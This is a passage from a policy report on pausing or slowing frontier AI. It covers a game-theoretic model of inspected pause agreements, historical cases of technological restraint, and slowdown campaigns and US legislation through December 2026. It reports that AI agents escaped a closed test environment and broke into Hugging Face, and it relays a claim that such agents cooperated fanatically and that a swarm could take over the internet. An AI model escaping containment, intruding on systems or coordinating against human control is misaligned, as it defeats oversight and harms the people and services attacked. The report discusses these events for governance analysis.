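| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
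| The takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

A longer takeoff makes the pause less effective but hardly changes how long the agreement can hold. With a longer takeoff and matched safety research, it can hold until month 31.7. The AI Futures Project's plan for the United States and China includes a five-year pause, so it would need cheaper inspections or a limit on chips. If a limit stopped compute from growing, the time a cheater needs would stop shrinking and there would be less overhang when the pause ended. However, governments would have to inspect chip factories as well as data centres.

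More evenly matched countries start with less time. A follower with as much compute as the leader could erase a six-month lead in 4.4 months. With Gan's main figure for the cost of inspections, no agreement between the two could start, but halving that cost would make one possible.

The clock may also make cheating look more tempting than it is. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader during a 36-month pause, but the leader still completes the takeoff first once the leader restarts. Cheating is worthwhile only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a war.

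Governments also have to believe that the danger is large enough to justify paying for inspections. When Gan replaces the assumed risks in the payoffs with those from the simulation, a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. For the first six months, the leader would then rather stay paused than respond to cheating by racing, so its threat to restart isn't believable. Safety research eventually makes the threat believable, and the agreement can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If a race carries only a 28% risk, the threat is believable immediately, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement fails almost at once. In that case, the agreement would last about five months if inspections cost half as much.

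## History: technologies that were delayed or given up

In Gan's model, governments can hold back AI for a year or two if inspections are cheap enough. The model can't show whether real governments, companies and scientists would try. They have tried to hold back other technologies, including some that well-informed people thought unstoppable.

### Two collections of cases

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has made the widest survey of such technologies. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes weapons, machines and research programmes that were delayed, abandoned or never built, although many people at the time thought they were inevitable. Maas has a longlist of about 160 candidates and says many of them need much more analysis.

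Some delays do not show that people can hold back a technology they know they could have. People wove cloth for five thousand years before anybody introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. Investors in England ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Abandoned weapons are more relevant. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust", and nobody built the 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

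Some of the explanations are doubtful. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a feeling that petrol cars were more masculine and better for touring, but the batteries of the time were also heavy and soon ran flat. He concludes that the record of restraint is better than national self-interest would predict, and better than people at the time often expected, but not that restraining AI would be easy.

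AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys of AI researchers, used a narrower definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where somebody could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching related writing, then picked promising ones to study. By October 2023, the group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed three investigated cases and 11 plausible ones not yet investigated.

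Jeffrey Heninger investigated three cases: nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Cooling the planet by geoengineering might be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost only a thousandth of that, but scientists and environmental groups have prevented even small experiments. Challenge trials might have made covid vaccines available more than a month earlier.

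AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* infers that social norms can outweigh incentives of this size, especially when regulators enforce them, and that scientists have the most influence while a technology is young. Climate scientists treated geoengineering research as taboo for decades. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. The biggest reason to doubt the inference is that a vaccine company doesn't earn a trillion dollars by ending a pandemic a month early, so its incentive may have been far smaller than the value to society.

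Both projects searched for cases of restraint, so their findings don't show how often attempts at restraint succeed. But the cases do refute the claim that people always build whatever is valuable and possible. Looking closely at a few of them helps show what made restraint work and how long it lasted.

### The spread of nuclear weapons

In a presidential debate in October 1960, John F. Kennedy warned of indications that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964, according to Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003). Five nations had nuclear weapons when 1964 ended. In March 1963, Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Gard, *JFK’s Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, 2012). Today there are nine, with an estimated 12,187 warheads between them in January 2026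 (SIPRI, 2026).

Kennedy based the 1963 warning on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) reproduces its country-by-country estimates. McNamara thought eight more states might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had done so by then. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa later built six bombs and dismantled them. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built any.

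The study rated each country's motivation separately from its ability. It estimated that Canada was only one or two years from a first test but called its motivation "very low". Forecasters who looked mainly at ability expected far too many nuclear states. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country able to build the bomb had yet resisted doing so.

Some early forecasts of the spread of nuclear weapons were much more accurate than the famous warnings suggest. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, by Carl Robichaud, cites a review which found that most classified and academic studies from 1949 to 1964 treated the spread as inevitable. But secret American intelligence estimates of 1963 and 1964 predicted no widespread proliferation over the following decade, according to Wilson Center's *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India’s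 Bomb But Not Israel’s*. In 1964 the analysts, who considered what each government wanted, judged India more likely than not to build a bomb, and Sweden and Japan less likely than not. Their worst mistake was about Israel, which they thought had probably not yet decided.

Forecasters also underestimated a country determined to race. In 1949 an American intelligence report gave 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most likely, but the Soviet Union tested one within months.

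Many governments that took steps towards a nuclear bomb later stopped. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that started one and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. So seven of the 17 gave up before they had a bomb, and South Africa gave up its weapons after acquiring them.

Countries had several reasons to go without nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend allies that did so, and the Soviet Union suppressed its allies' ambitions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 opened civilian reactors to inspection. After India's nuclear test, exporting countries agreed to restrict sales of sensitive equipment. Countries that sought the bomb also risked sanctions or attack, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. The Asterisk essay suggests that a growing norm against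 having the bomb may have mattered more than any of these.

Nobody can be sure how much the treaty itself achieved, because we can't observe what would have happened without it. Sceptics say that it merely attracted countries that had no intention of building a bomb. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* argues that it probably did restrain some countries, since inspections make cheating easier to detect. But Iraq signed and still came perhaps within a year of a first test before the 1991 Gulf War exposed its programme. Thirteen statistical studies have reached differing results, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*.

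The pessimistic forecasts may themselves have helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons. In January 1965 a committee appointed by President Johnson advised that a major effort could halt or slow it (*Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation*, State Department). *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that officials who expected civilian reactors to lead to bombs adopted policies that made this less likely, so their belief was partly a self-defeating prophecy. Governments seem to have responded to a belief in inevitability by trying to prevent the outcome, though such a belief can also lead companies to race.

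Nuclear non-proliferation has lasted more than sixty years and is the most impressive case of restraint on record. But it is not a close comparison with AI, because it restrained newcomers, while people who want to slow AI mostly want the leaders to stop. The countries that already had the bomb went on building, and when the Cold War ended the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons between them.

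The restraint is also under strain. In *Trump's war with Iran may be ushering in a new nuclear age*, Martin, Tirone and Doyle reported in March 2026 that more than 20 further states have the industry and expertise to start developing a bomb. Chatham House's *The Iran war risks triggering a new wave of nuclear proliferation* (2026) notes that the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February, and that public opinion in Turkey, Poland and South Korea seems to be shifting in favour of having a bomb. If several of these countries build one, the forecasts of 1963 will seem to have been wrong only about the timing.

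### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the United States had to decide whether to develop a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful. In October a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime bomb laboratory, unanimously advised against an all-out effort, even though they thought a concerted one had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Most of them hoped that an American refusal would set an example, and the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to pledge not to build one either.

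The restraint lasted three months. On 31 January 1950 President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead, after his advisers told him that the Soviets could build one too. American scientists found a workable design in 1951 and tested it in November 1952. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion, and in November 1955 it tested one comparable in design to the American bomb.

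Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have waited to develop the hydrogen bomb. It already had very large conventional atomic bombs, he argued, and if the Soviets had tested a hydrogen bomb first, it could have caught up before they had a usable arsenal. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of stupidity. Both could be right, since waiting might have been safe for the United States even if it didn't persuade the Soviet Union to stop.

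In that case the world would have gained a few years at most, much as it does when the leader pauses alone in Gan's model. Truman's advisers compared building the bomb with letting the Soviets have it alone, and hardly considered how long a pause could safely last. This is the least encouraging precedent for AI, because the two rivals had no way to inspect each other's laboratories and each believed the other would gain a great advantage by going first.

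### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms). One kind would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. Another would have put genes from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, into bacteria that could live in the human gut. Nobody knew how likely an accident was. The letter also called for an international meeting early the next year, so the moratorium had a planned end.

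In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments and kept a few experiments off limits. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health issued binding rules for the researchers it funded. The feared epidemics did not occur, and the rules soon became looser. By 1982, patients could buy insulin made by modified bacteria.

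As far as anyone knows, scientists around the world complied with the moratorium. They gave up little, since it lasted only seven months and covered only some experiments. Conditions were also unusually good, because only a few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public grants, and leading researchers had proposed the pause themselves. There was hardly any industry to object, since the first large biotechnology company, Genentech, wasn't founded until 1976.

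Asilomar is the best precedent for a pause that people used well. The scientists knew what they needed to decide before work resumed, and they decided it. It is much weaker evidence on whether people can stop an industry that already earns a lot of money.

### Edited babies

Sandberg notes in *Differential Technology Development* that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane discussed using genetic engineering to improve human health in 1923. Editing human genes became practical only after 2012, with CRISPR, a cheap and precise method for editing DNA. Many observers then expected that some country or clinic would soon produce edited children, who could pass the changes on to their descendants.

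In December 2015, scientists at an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to create babies from gene-edited embryos until the method was safe and society broadly agreed. Congress barred the US drug regulator from considering applications to try it. Even so, in November 2018 He Jiankui announced in China that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. Scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

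No clinic has openly followed him. Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020 and found that 75 countries prohibited the practice and none expressly allowed it. Grace finds this remarkable because countries have held back without explicitly coordinating, even though editing could in theory make their populations more competitive.

The temptation to edit embryos may be weaker than it sounds, because parents who risk passing on a serious genetic disease can usually have embryos tested and choose a healthy one, and nobody yet knows how to edit an embryo for high intelligence. Sandberg thinks bans on human cloning worked simply because hardly anyone wanted it, and the same could be true of embryo editing. The ban on editing would be seriously tested for the first time if editing became safe and clearly useful.

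### Nuclear power, a delay that did harm

In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 1,000 nuclear reactors running by 2000, but it had just over 100. AI Impacts dates resistance to nuclear power from 1964, when a utility cancelled a plant at Bodega Bay in California after local protests. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in 1987. Germany decided to close all its reactors in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, and shut the last one in 2023.

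Regulation slowed nuclear power as much as bans did. According to AI Impacts, safety oversight raised the cost of building an American nuclear plant about tenfold. Until around 1970, the cost had fallen by a roughly constant fraction with each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity. When companies built fewer plants and tried fewer new designs, they learned less about building them cheaply and safely, and the high cost led them to build even fewer. Besides opposition, economic conditions also held back construction. Electricity demand grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates hurt any project that took ten years to build.

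Burning coal and gas instead killed people through air pollution. AI Impacts puts the loss in the countries that resisted nuclear power at between 1,000 and 10,000 lives a year. Other estimates vary widely because they assume different alternatives:

- Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year from the German closures after 2011. They modelled hour by hour which power plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open, and found that mostly coal plants and imports had filled the gap.
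- Lang (2017), in *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates*, estimated that the world could have avoided up to 9.5 million deaths by 2015. This assumes that the falling costs and rapid construction of the 1960s would have continued for over forty years, and that every extra unit of nuclear electricity would have replaced coal or gas.

The German estimate is much more reliable than Lang's, because the reactors already existed and it requires estimating only what the same grid would have done over a few years. Lang's figure is an upper limit, because few technologies keep up their early growth for four decades and countries would eventually have run short of coal plants to replace.

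The number of deaths caused by closing a nuclear reactor depends mostly on what replaces it. A one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time generates about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. *Electricity generation and health* (Markandya and Wilkinson, 2007) estimated that air pollution from European power plants killed about 24.5 people per terawatt-hour for coal and 2.8 for gas. At those rates, closing the reactor causes about 190 deaths a year if coal replaces it, about 20 if gas does, and hardly any if wind and solar do.

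Opponents of nuclear power were trying to prevent accidents. The World Health Organization and other agencies estimated in 2005 that Chernobyl, the worst so far, might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation, and other estimates are several times higher. At 1,100 deaths a year, the German closures would kill more than 4,000 people in less than four years. People had seen the accident on television, but nobody can identify which individuals the additional coal smoke killed.

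Medicine has similar cases, which are harder to measure. Grace notes that from the 1970s to the 2000s, the US drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. We can't blame the ban for all those deaths, because nobody knows whether the trials would have produced a working vaccine.

AI Impacts suggests that such mistakes happen because people blame a regulator for approving something that goes wrong, but give it little credit for approvals that go well and rarely notice the benefits lost when it refuses something. Caution can also prevent people from learning whether it is necessary. Opponents of geoengineering experiments say that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but showing this would require experiments. An AI regulator with the same incentives might continue a pause long after it had stopped being useful.

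The five cases differ mainly in who wanted the technology and who could stop them:

| Technology | Forecast at the time | Means of delay | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons in more countries | 15 to 25 nuclear states in the 1970s | Defence guarantees, inspections, export controls, threats | Over 60 years | Still holds, with nine nuclear states |
| Hydrogen bomb | Better than even chance within five years | Scientists' advice | 3 months | Fear of a Soviet bomb |
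| Recombinant DNA | Unknown chance of a dangerous microbe | Voluntary moratorium | 7 months | Agreed safety rules |
| Edited babies | A clinic would soon try | National bans and professional disgrace | Since 2015, with one known breach | Still holds |
| Civil nuclear power | 1,000 American reactors by 2000 | Protest, regulation, national bans | Decades | Still holds in some countries |

### Why the record is hard to read

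Technologies that nobody built are easy to overlook. Maas argues that people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties better than abandoned designs. Historians may also assume that a government dropped a project because it would never have worked, even if the real reason was fear or a treaty. *Technologies in Decline* describes an "innovation bias" among scholars, who study how technologies rise much more than how they fall. Companies' decisions are even less visible. Chappidi and Singh (2026) point out in *To Build or Not to Build?* that research on responsible AI usually examines systems already in use and rarely covers decisions not to build a system.

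This suggests that people have shown restraint more often than the known cases indicate. But failed attempts at restraint are also easy to overlook, because the technology becomes so ordinary that people forget anyone opposed it. Sandberg mentions bills in the US Congress to outlaw the phonograph and the video recorder, and a Canadian ban on margarine that lasted from 1886 to 1949, largely because of lobbying by dairy farmers. Nobody has counted the serious attempts at restraint, so it is unclear how encouraging the 160 cases on Maas's longlist are. The record would be very encouraging if they came from 200 attempts, but not if they came from 5,000.

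The known successes may also be the easy cases. A country that already has atomic bombs loses little by giving up radioactive dust as a weapon. Many of the other examples involve only one country, and if Italy bans a technology that France builds, the ban delays it in Italy but not in the world. For AI, the difference between national and worldwide delay matters most, because the leading country has a rival close behind.

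### Where AI resembles the successes

Sandberg concludes from his examples that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the rewards are large, or when many parties are involved. None of the bans he examined was completely effective.

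Training the most capable AI systems still requires infrastructure that is hard to hide. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (not Matthew Barnett, who favours acceleration) estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026) that it may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, and a handful of factories make nearly all the best chips, using equipment from even fewer suppliers. In this respect, chips resemble enriched uranium, which gave nuclear inspectors something definite to look for.

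The resemblance is only partial, because an enrichment plant has few uses, whereas a data centre that trains a dangerous model can look much like one that runs a search engine, as AI Impacts points out. Inspectors would have to monitor what the chips are doing as well as where they are. Barnett thinks this may be possible, but governments have never tried it on a large scale.

The number of people who can advance AI is also fairly small, as it was for recombinant DNA. But scientists have the most influence early in a field's development, and AI is no longer new. Thousands of researchers have built careers in it, and the most important of them work for competing companies, whereas Berg's colleagues could mostly decide for themselves whether to pause.

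### Where AI resembles the failures

Commercial demand is the most obvious difference between AI and the technologies that were successfully delayed or given up. AI Impacts estimates that countries gave up $1–10 billion a year by resisting nuclear power, while companies now spend about $840 billion a year on data centres and their equipment. Investors plainly expect to get that money back, though spending isn't the same as value. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that AI's most common uses are likely to be commercial, and that AI is harder to keep from others than nuclear technology.

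According to Maas, past restraint was easier when a project had a long and uncertain path to completion with no profitable product along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI companies sell a profitable product at nearly every step, and no single institution controls the field. Public dislike is the only one of these conditions that may now favour restraint, since many more Americans worry about AI than when Maas was writing.

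A finished AI model also spreads like other software. In the 1990s the US government tried to keep strong encryption from leaving the country, and failed largely because anyone could copy the code. The files of the largest open AI models fit on a cheap disk, at about a terabyte, and a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few. Barnett therefore thinks governments have to prevent dangerous models from being trained, since they could never be sure afterwards that every copy was gone.

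Controls on training also weaken with time. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 100 in a little over six years at the slow end, or in about 20 months at the fast end. Enriching uranium has become easier since 1945, but much more slowly. A long pause would therefore have to restrict some research as well as chips, and research is much harder to inspect than factories.

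The politics of slowing AI look more like those of the hydrogen bomb than those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five countries kept their nuclear weapons and the rest agreed to go without. According to *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, non-proliferation combined with norms about use is the only multilateral approach to powerful military technologies that has a strong historical precedent. But a version for AI that let American companies carry on while others stopped would give China little reason to sign. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues from the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, that rivals are unlikely to find a plan fair if it locks in one country's lead.

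### How much success would be enough

Limiting the spread of AI as successfully as that of nuclear weapons might not be enough. Five more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since Kennedy's warning in 1963, and none of them has used one. AI Impacts notes that the risks of most earlier technologies grew with the number of plants or weapons, whereas a single AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, a regime that stopped most developers would still fail if it missed one.

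That objection is decisive against a permanent ban but weaker against a delay. South Africa built nuclear weapons and gene-edited children were born in China, but both happened later than they might have. Someone who believes AI will come anyway but wants it to come later can accept restrictions that start to be broken after ten years, if a ten-year delay is worthwhile.

A more serious problem is how long the regime would take to build. The Asterisk essay cites nuclear controls as an encouraging example because they started weak and governments strengthened them over three decades, after shocks such as India's test and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. Governments trying to control AI through chips could have much less time. Even if computing needs fall only threefold a year, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need fewer than 25 in eight years, so inspectors would have to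 search office buildings.

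## Campaigns and proposals for a slowdown, 2023 to 2026

Campaigners have been asking for slower AI for less than four years, whereas governments spent about three decades strengthening the controls on nuclear technology. People outside the industry first asked for a short pause and later for a ban. In 2026, employees and heads of the leading companies began to ask for slower progress. Their request is more modest, and they are much better placed to carry it out.

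### From a six-month pause to a ban

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to spend the time writing shared safety rules with outside experts. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and Elon Musk.

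No laboratory announced a pause and no government imposed one, and in July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. Many of the people building AI agreed with the campaigners that it was dangerous but not that it should be paused. In May hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis signed it, though none of them had signed the letter.

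In October 2025 the same institute organised a much more demanding statement. It called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and until the public strongly supports building it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that tens of thousands of people signed. The first condition would be hard to meet. AI Impacts' surveys found that AI researchers disagree widely about the size of the risk, and nobody has said who would decide when they had reached a consensus.

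### The draft treaty of November 2025

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty to put such a prohibition into practice. The United States and China would lead a coalition and run its executive council. Other countries would join in return for security and access to AI infrastructure, or under pressure from sanctions. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

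The treaty's main limit is on the computation used to train a model. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban would start below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, so nobody could legally train its equal in the same way. People could keep using existing models.

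To enforce the limit, governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and check how they are used. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. A group hiding that many could cross the lower threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper one.

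Better algorithms would gradually make smaller training runs more dangerous, so the treaty would also forbid research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to find such research, which is much harder to inspect than chips.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their treaty the world would lose some of AI's benefits, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, investors would lose money, and some kinds of authoritarian rule could become easier. They accept these drawbacks because they think a 10% chance of extinction is intolerable, and because regulators of nuclear power and other industries already guard against far less likely and far smaller disasters. They estimate that the United States would gain only about six months by stopping alone, and that a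 joint halt with China would gain a couple of years before somebody else caught up. Only a worldwide treaty could make a halt last as long as they think safety research needs.

They concede that there is no political will for such a treaty. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders probably came closest in September 2026, when he proposed forcing a pause and making the most advanced AI illegal.

### The companies ask for a slower pace

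As late as January 2026, Amodei described what lay ahead as "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed environment during a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

A week later, about 1,200 employees of the leading companies, Amodei among them, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for preparation, not an immediate change of pace, so people could sign without agreeing that it was time to slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further in a comment quoted in Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers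 want governments ready to slow AI progress*. Gao thinks that going slower would give people time they badly need, but that nobody is willing to stop alone.

Altman did not sign, but said in an interview published the same day that the industry might have to slow down to let society adapt. He wanted the companies to do so without appearing to collude or to write rules in their own favour (AFP, *'AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare'*, 2026). By September his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace" until the companies had agreed on shared safety standards (Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026).

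On 12 September, Amodei went beyond the July statement by asking for slower progress now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gives two reasons for the change. He says AI has been improving much faster since about the summer, mostly because it now helps to build its successors. He also says the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together with what he calls fanatical devotion, even sacrificing themselves for the group. He thinks a swarm with the same faults but greater abilities could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

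He also says he thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because safety researchers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them to prevent a takeover would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how AI goes wrong and how to build it better.

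This is a good argument about laboratory research, and it is consistent with Bostrom's view that a late pause achieves more than an early one. It is much weaker for other uses of the time. Working out how inspectors could verify what a data centre is doing, or writing a law on outside audits, does not require a deceptive model. Amodei's fellow signatories complained in July 2026 that the world had no tools for pacing AI, and governments could have spent the three previous years developing them. The interest created by a six-month pause might have changed that, even if the pause itself had not.

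Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check its promises and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
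3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, that each side can verify.

A company acting alone can take only the first step, which doesn't slow AI development by itself. That step matters because rivals are unlikely to keep to a limit unless someone can check that the others are complying.

In the second part of the essay, from November, Amodei proposes five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models in general. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. He therefore disagrees with Scher and colleagues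 largely about how hard the safety problem is.

### Replies from rivals, Washington and Beijing

Musk was the first rival to answer, saying "Dario is right". He also reshared an interview in which he had suggested that competitors test one another's models before release. Musk had signed the 2023 letter, although Berkowitz describes him as having stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators as well. The next day he added that companies need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law, according to The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Hassabis thought the direction was right but the details needed work. In July he had proposed an industry standards body that would test models before release and might one day coordinate a slowdown, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*.

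The four men agreed in these replies that AI should advance more slowly, but none of them gave a number for the slowdown or said who would measure it.

President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown. On 13 September he said that "negative forces" were warning about things that wouldn't happen (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). The next day he called the warnings a hoax while phoning in to a conference where Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was speaking. He mainly argued that the United States is ahead of China and must stay ahead. He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them (The Straits Times, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

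Congress split mostly along party lines. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, warned that hasty regulation could help China, but wanted to meet the companies to agree on safeguards. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, demanded immediate action, and Ro Khanna, another Democrat, called for a full pause on AI that improves itself (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*).

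The Chinese government objected more to Amodei's terms than to the idea of a slowdown. Amodei had asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt the governance of AI and that all parties should work together. The state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

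Amodei wants to deny China chips to protect the American lead, because American companies can slow down only for as long as it lasts. But the third step of his plan requires China's agreement, and the chip controls give Beijing a reason to suspect the whole proposal. The two aims may still be compatible, since the United States and the Soviet Union limited their arsenals while each tried to keep technology from the other. Xi Jinping visited Washington later in September, and the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

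### What became binding by December 2026

On 29 September Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Each company promised internal monitoring of its models, a team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to receive the reports (Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply (NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). The signatories accepted that governments might later turn the promises into law.

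None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. That probably explains why Huang, who considers the risks overblown, could sign the same document as Amodei. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

On 3 December, the White House announced deadlines for the accord. The six companies are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

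Congress has passed nothing. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
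- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that would regulate pace directly, but most of its measures would start 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would take effect in mid-2028. The AI Futures Project expects automated AI research in 2027, and if that is even roughly right, the limits on pace would come after the acceleration they are meant to control.

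The existing binding rules are state laws that require disclosure but do not limit the pace of AI development. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Embedded evaluation is also voluntary, but it has begun. Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff members had access like that of employees (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The company can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Amodei's first step has therefore advanced furthest. It is also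 the least burdensome, and the only one that needed nobody else's consent.

### Measuring the pace

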